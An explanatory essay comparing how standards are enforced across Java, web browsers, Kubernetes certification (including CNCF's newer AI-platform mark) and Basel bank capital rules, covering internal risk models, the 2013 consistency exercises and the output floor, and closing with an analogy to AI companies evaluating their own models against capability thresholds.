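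New features still often begin in one browser. Microsoft writes that many of the areas in the 2025 project first appeared in Chromium, the open-source software on which Chrome and Edge are based, then became standards and later reached the other browsers. This process adds extensions to the shared standard instead of banning them, and it gives Google and Microsoft a head start because their browsers already have the feature when the others begin work on it.

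### Kubernetes: open tests and a name that expires

Companies use Kubernetes to run large collections of programs, restart those that fail and add copies when demand rises. Anyone may modify the open-source code, and many companies sell their own versions. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, oversees the project and started a certification programme in 2017. CNCF's *Certified Kubernetes Software Conformance* lists more than 90 certified products.

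To get its Kubernetes product certified, a company runs the official tests on it and submits the results to a public website. The CNCF charged a fee, except to its members and non-profit organisations (CNCF, 2019). Customers can run the same tests on a product they have bought, so a company that faked its results would risk being caught.

To be certified, a product must pass every required test. *How I Contributed to the CNCF Kubernetes Conformance Program*, an account by someone who submitted results, reports 424 tests for version 1.34. The project's developers choose them from a larger set they use to test Kubernetes itself. Each chosen test must cover a finished feature that every installation must have, and must give reliable results on any company's computers. The certification therefore doesn't cover experimental or optional features. CNCF acknowledges that a product may fail because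 a test is faulty, and it keeps a public record of faulty tests.

In return, the company may display the "Certified Kubernetes" mark and use "Kubernetes" in its product's name, as in "Acme Kubernetes Engine". CNCF says a certified version can include patches and additional software. The vendor doesn't have to remove its extensions or get them approved.

Certification applies to one version of Kubernetes and lapses after about a year. According to a notice reproduced in StarlingX's *Your v1.18 Certified Kubernetes Expires May 26, 2021*, the right to use the certification mark ends 12 months after the release of that version or nine months after the release of the next one, whichever is later. Version 1.18 came out on 25 March 2020 and version 1.19 on 26 August, so certification for 1.18 lasted until 26 May 2021, nine months after the release of 1.19.

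If certification didn't expire, a company could pass once and keep the mark while its product fell years behind. Certified products can still be on different versions of Kubernetes, because CNCF accepts results for the current version and the two before it. A customer should therefore check the version number as well as the mark.

### The newer mark for AI workloads

In November 2025, CNCF launched a second programme for platforms that run AI models. These platforms need features that ordinary programs often don't, such as a standard way to share specialised chips. The 2026 version requires, among other things, that a running model can get more memory or processing power without a restart. According to CNCF (2026), the number of certified platforms grew from 18 to 31 in roughly the first four months.

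The AI mark depends much more on what vendors say about their own products. Under CNCF's *k8s-ai-conformance*, a vendor fills in a checklist, links to public documents showing how it meets each requirement, and proves that it has the ordinary Kubernetes certification. CNCF reviews the submission, usually within ten business days. The vendor doesn't have to run a common set of automated AI tests.

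CNCF planned to introduce such tests in 2026. In March, its chief technology officer, Chris Aniszczyk, already spoke of "rigorous, automated verification", although the same announcement listed this as a plan. In September, Cozystack (2026) reported that its product met all twelve requirements and that CNCF had accepted its self-assessment. Both the older and newer marks use the word "certified", but customers can repeat the tests behind the older mark, while for the newer one they can only read the supporting documents.

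The AI programme now has a better place to keep its tests. It began as a working group, which under Kubernetes rules is temporary and can't own code. Muñoz and Goyal (2026) report in *From Working Group to SIG Architecture* that it has since become part of the permanent group responsible for the design of Kubernetes. The ordinary certification also moved from a working group to that permanent group. The AI programme's slides, hosted by Kubernetes contributors, include the promise "Write once, run anywhere", which was Sun's slogan for Java.

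### Tests, penalties and extensions compared

| | Java, 1996–2001 | Web browsers | Kubernetes, ordinary certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the tests | Sun | Browser makers and other contributors, in a public collection | The open-source project, while CNCF accepts or rejects the results |
| What counts as a pass | Passing Sun's tests | No pass mark, only a published percentage | Passing every required test |
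| What a vendor loses by failing | The logo, and possibly the right to ship the product | Its standing on a public scoreboard | The mark and the right to use "Kubernetes" in the product's name |
| Vendor extensions | Banned if they break compatibility | Once labelled with prefixes, now often absorbed into the standard | Allowed alongside the tested core |

Under rules like those for Kubernetes, the keywords Microsoft added to Java might have been acceptable, because programmers could switch them off and use the standard language. But Microsoft's version would have failed for leaving out the Java Native Interface, if Sun had made that a required feature. The Kubernetes rules are stricter about omissions than additions, which makes sense when customers mainly want to know that their existing programs will run.

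Vendors are more likely to accept a test result from a group in which they have a say, so it matters who owns the tests. Sun, which owned the Java tests, competed with Microsoft. CNCF, which owns the Kubernetes tests, doesn't sell a version of Kubernetes, though its members do. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Red Hat help lead CNCF's AI programme, so companies with products to certify help write the requirements. They can stop each other from writing a test that favours one product, but they have less reason to add a requirement that all of them would fail.

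A penalty also works only if the vendor needs what it would lose. Microsoft could do without Sun's logo because people bought Windows anyway. A small company that sells a version of Kubernetes has much less power over its customers, who may want the option to switch suppliers, so it could lose sales if it lost the Kubernetes name. Browser makers have no certificate to lose, but their users notice when websites don't work. Mozilla raised Firefox's score from 46 to 99 during the 2025 project without a legal threat.

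Labeling extensions is the weakest of the three ways to handle them if the wrong people see the labels. MLPerf puts its open or closed division label next to each result, where buyers can read it. A browser prefix appeared only in a page's code, so the designer who wrote it knew the feature was experimental, but a visitor who saw a broken page did not. The court-ordered warning about Microsoft's Java went to developers, who could at least avoid the extensions before their users depended on them.

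Kubernetes customers have to handle this problem themselves. A company that uses only the certified features should be able to switch vendors with little trouble. If it has built its systems around the first vendor's extra storage or security tools, it may have to rebuild those systems, even though both products carry the same certification mark.

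## Bank capital rules: one formula, each bank's own risk model

Every company that wants the Kubernetes mark has to pass the same tests. Bank regulators also apply one formula to all banks, but they let large banks estimate some of the numbers in it with their own models.

The formula comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that agrees on minimum rules for international banks. Each country then has to write the rules into its own law. A bank funds its loans partly with debt, such as customers' deposits, and partly with capital, which is mainly money from shareholders and past profits. When borrowers fail to repay, the capital absorbs the losses. The rules therefore require more capital for riskier assets:

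capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

To calculate its risk-weighted assets (RWA), a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight. A €100 million loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50 million. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the minimum ratio of capital to RWA at 8%, with buffers on top.

Most banks use the standardised approach, in which supervisors set the weights. With a supervisor's permission, a bank can instead estimate how likely each borrower is to default and, in the advanced version, how much of the loan it would then lose. A formula in the rules turns these estimates into a weight. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that a bank's own model should measure risk more accurately than standard weights, but adds that banks have an incentive to keep their own weights low.

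### An invented example: the same loans, 12.5% and 8.3%

Suppose two banks, Cedar and Elm, each have €50 million of capital and hold identical loans worth €1,000 million. Both follow the rules, but their models give the loans different average risk weights. Cedar's model gives them 40%, so the bank has risk-weighted assets of €400 million and a capital ratio of 12.5%. Elm's model gives them 60%, so its risk-weighted assets are €600 million and its capital ratio is 8.3%.

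Cedar's lower weight also lets it lend much more. At the 8% minimum, ignoring the buffers, €50 million of capital supports €625 million of risk-weighted assets. Cedar can therefore add about €560 million of similar loans, while Elm can add only about €40 million. If Elm's estimate is right, Cedar's true ratio after that lending would be 5.3%, although it would still report 8%.

### Three exercises in 2013

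An outsider who sees a low average risk weight can't easily tell whether the bank has safe loans or an optimistic model. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) found that banks' public disclosures weren't good enough to tell the two apart. The Committee therefore asked banks to run their models on identical hypothetical portfolios.

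| Report | What the banks assessed | Banks | How far the results spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | Mostly simple trading positions | 15 | Standard deviation of 31% of the average capital requirement |
| July 2013 | Loans and similar assets: governments, banks and companies | 32 | Capital ratios from 8% to 12% where the benchmark was 10% |
| December 2013 | Simple and complex trading positions | 17 | Capital requirements from €6.3 million to €19.7 million for the largest portfolio |

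According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (July 2013), the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but disagreed about how risky they were. For example, two banks might both consider an airline twice as likely to default as a supermarket, but one might put the airline's chance of default at 1% and the supermarket's at 0.5%, while the other puts them at 2% and 1%.

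The 8% and 12% figures are outliers, and most banks were closer to 10%. Still, with the same capital, a bank at 8% must have calculated 50% more risk-weighted assets than a bank at 12%. Estimates varied least for companies and most for governments. Governments and banks rarely default, so there is little data to check a model against.

Every bank in the hypothetical exercises assessed the same assets, so differences in risk can't explain the spread. The Committee also studied the actual assets of more than 100 banks. It concluded that differences in what the banks owned explained most of the variation in their average risk weights, but that the practices of banks and supervisors also had a material effect.

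The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, made a less reassuring estimate. GlobalCapital's *Bank models create half of all RWA variation, says EBA* reports that differences in balance sheets and regulation left half of the variation unexplained. The banks' methods probably don't account for all of that half, because loans of the same type can carry different risks. Two banks may each have 60% of their assets in mortgages, but one may lend to people with much less secure incomes.

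The trading exercises gave more detail about the causes. Banks measure trading risk partly with value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only 1% of the time. Supervisors multiply this figure by at least 3 to set the capital requirement, and by more for some banks. In the January report, these multipliers accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Supervisors usually didn't disclose each bank's multiplier, so investors couldn't correct for it.

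By December, supervisors' multipliers were closer together. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) calculated the results with every multiplier set at 3, and the range for the largest portfolio was still €6.3 million to €19.7 million. The Committee attributed the vast majority of the variation to the banks' modelling choices.

One of those choices was how much credit to give for diversification, since different positions are unlikely to lose money at once. For the largest portfolio, this credit reduced the total value at risk by between 60% and 87%, depending on the bank. If the risks of the separate positions added up to €100 million, one bank would count €40 million and another €13 million. Banks also used market data from periods of different lengths. When the Committee removed differences in the data period and two other settings, the variation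 in value at risk fell by about a third.

The December exercise used volunteer banks and artificial portfolios, so it shows how far results can differ, but results for real trading books may differ less. The Committee didn't try to decide which bank was right or how much variation was acceptable. It also wanted to keep some variety, because banks that all use the same model could make the financial system less stable, for instance by all selling the same assets on the same day.

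### Fewer models, more disclosure and a floor

In December 2017, the Committee agreed on reforms that restrict models most where data is scarce. Banks can no longer use the advanced approach for loans to other financial institutions, or to companies in groups with annual revenue above €500 million. They can't use their own credit models for shares at all. They can still use their own models for consumer loans, but the rules set minimum values for some estimates. One standard method replaced four for operational risk, such as losses from fraud, system failures and fines.

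Banks that use models must also disclose their risk-weighted assets under the standardised approach, according to the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms*. Readers can then compare Cedar and Elm on the same basis.

The EBA's *Report on variability of Risk Weighted Assets for Market Risk Portfolios* (2013) covers a test the agency ran in parallel with the Basel Committee's. This benchmarking has since become a regular part of EU supervision. Banks run their models on common portfolios, and supervisors follow up on unusual results.

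The last remedy, the output floor, limits how much a bank can gain from its models. The bank must use whichever of these two figures is higher:

- the total risk-weighted assets from the methods it normally uses, including its models
- 72.5% of the total under the standardised approach

In the Committee's example, a bank's normal methods give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standardised approach gives 140. The floor is 0.725 × 140 = 101.5, so the bank must use 101.5. If it has capital of 10, its capital ratio falls from 13.2% to 9.9%.

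Suppose the standard weight for Cedar's and Elm's loans is 80%. Each bank then has standardised risk-weighted assets of €800 million and a floor of €580 million. Cedar's ratio drops from 12.5% to 8.6%, while Elm's stays at 8.3% because its own figure is already above the floor. The gap between the two ratios shrinks from 4.2 percentage points to 0.3.

The floor won't always work this well. It doesn't affect banks whose models are unusually cautious, and it applies only to the total, so higher estimates for some types of asset can offset a very low estimate for another. In the Committee's example, one asset class has a modelled figure of 5 and a standard figure of 32. The floor may also do little to narrow the differences between banks' estimates for government debt, on which they disagreed most. Credit Benchmark, a credit data company, noted that banks' models gave this debt higher weights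 than the standardised approach did.

A floor also needs to be based on a calculation that banks can't influence. In the December exercise, the Committee looked at a type of complex credit trade that already had a floor. That floor was calculated using the banks' own estimates of default and loss, and the results varied more than those of any model, including the model the floor was supposed to limit. The 2017 floor avoids this problem by keeping banks' internal credit and market risk models out of the standard calculation.

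### When a low estimate is right

The main objection to the floor is that it penalises banks whose low risk estimates are correct. Suppose a bank's loans are safe enough to justify a weight of 20%, while the standard weight is 40%. The floor raises the bank's weight to 29%, so it needs 45% more capital than the risk justifies. The floor is meant to make banks safer, but it would also reward this bank for taking more risk. The bank could switch to riskier loans with the same standard weight without needing more capital, as long as its modelled total stayed below the floor. Credit Benchmark warned after the July 2013 report that floors and fixed values risked "negating the intent of Basel".

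But supervisors often can't tell an accurate low estimate from an optimistic one. For example, two models might put each of 1,000 borrowers' yearly chance of default at 0.05% and 0.1%. If defaults are independent, the probability of a year without any is 61% under the first model and 37% under the second. Such a year would be unsurprising under either model, even though the second predicts twice as many defaults. The floor also still lets a bank with a good model reduce its risk-weighted assets by up to 27.5%.

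This reply is convincing for loans to governments, banks and very large companies. It is weaker for mortgages and credit cards, because a big lender sees enough defaults to check its estimates. The Committee recognised this difference when it let banks keep their models for consumer loans, but the floor applies to both kinds of loan. A careful mortgage lender therefore has the best case against the floor.

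### Uneven adoption of the floor

Countries had also applied an earlier shared floor differently. The Basel Committee blamed differing interpretations and the floor's reliance on the original Basel rules, which many banks and countries no longer used.

The new floor was due to start at 50% in January 2022 and reach 72.5% five years later. The Committee postponed the start to January 2023, and the largest jurisdictions took longer still. The EU began applying its version of the reforms in January 2025 and is phasing in the floor, while the UK set its start for January 2027. According to Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III*, the UK's version largely follows Basel's risk weights and omits the EU's "support factors", which reduce the capital needed for certain loans.

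The US has not finished its rules. In 2023, regulators proposed changes that they estimated would raise capital requirements by 16% for the affected banking groups, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the proposal failed after opposition from Congress, the banking industry and some of the Federal Reserve's governors. Regulators made a new proposal in March 2026. The Federal Reserve's board will vote on the final rules on 10 December, according to the investment newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026).

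Large US banks now calculate their capital needs in two ways and must meet the higher result, as Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* explains. Under the March proposal, they would make a single calculation, using no models of their own for credit or operational risk and only restricted ones for trading, so a floor would have little left to limit. The Basel rules allow this, since a country that permits no internal models still complies.

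Cedar could therefore report three different ratios for the same loans and capital, depending on where it was based, and all three countries could say they were applying the Basel rules. With the floor at its starting level of 50%, it would report 12.5%, because half of €800 million is the same figure its model gives. With the full floor it would report 8.6%. In a country that allowed only standard weights it would report 6.3%, fall below the minimum and need another €14 million of capital.

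### Banks' models and AI companies' tests

An AI company that tests its own model against its own capability threshold is in a similar position to Cedar. Both choose many of the methods they use, and both save money when the result is low. But Cedar at least has to meet a minimum ratio that it didn't choose.

Banks also need a supervisor's approval before using their own risk models to set capital requirements. During the December exercise, international teams of supervisors visited six of the 17 banks to ask why their results differed. AI companies don't need anyone's approval for their test methods, although the EU's AI Office can demand their records and run its own tests on their models.

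Real losses also provide a frequent check on some of a bank's estimates. If a bank estimates the loss it should exceed on 1% of days, it should see larger losses two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days. A bank that sees them 15 times almost certainly has a bad risk model. An AI company that judges its AI model unable to help with a biological attack gets no such feedback. Its position is closer to that of a bank lending to governments that almost never default, the kind of lending for which the Basel Committee trusted banks' data least.

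Finally, supervisors who don't trust a bank's model can fall back on the standard weights, though these are crude. The common floor that Anterola and colleagues proposed for cyberattacks would need an agreed test to serve as a similar fallback, and no such test exists yet for biology.

The hypothetical portfolios would be easier to copy, because they don't require anyone to know the right answer. A regulator could give several AI companies the same records of a model's attempts at a simulated cyberattack and ask each company whether the model had crossed that company's threshold. Since the evidence would be identical, any disagreement would come from the companies' thresholds or how they apply them.
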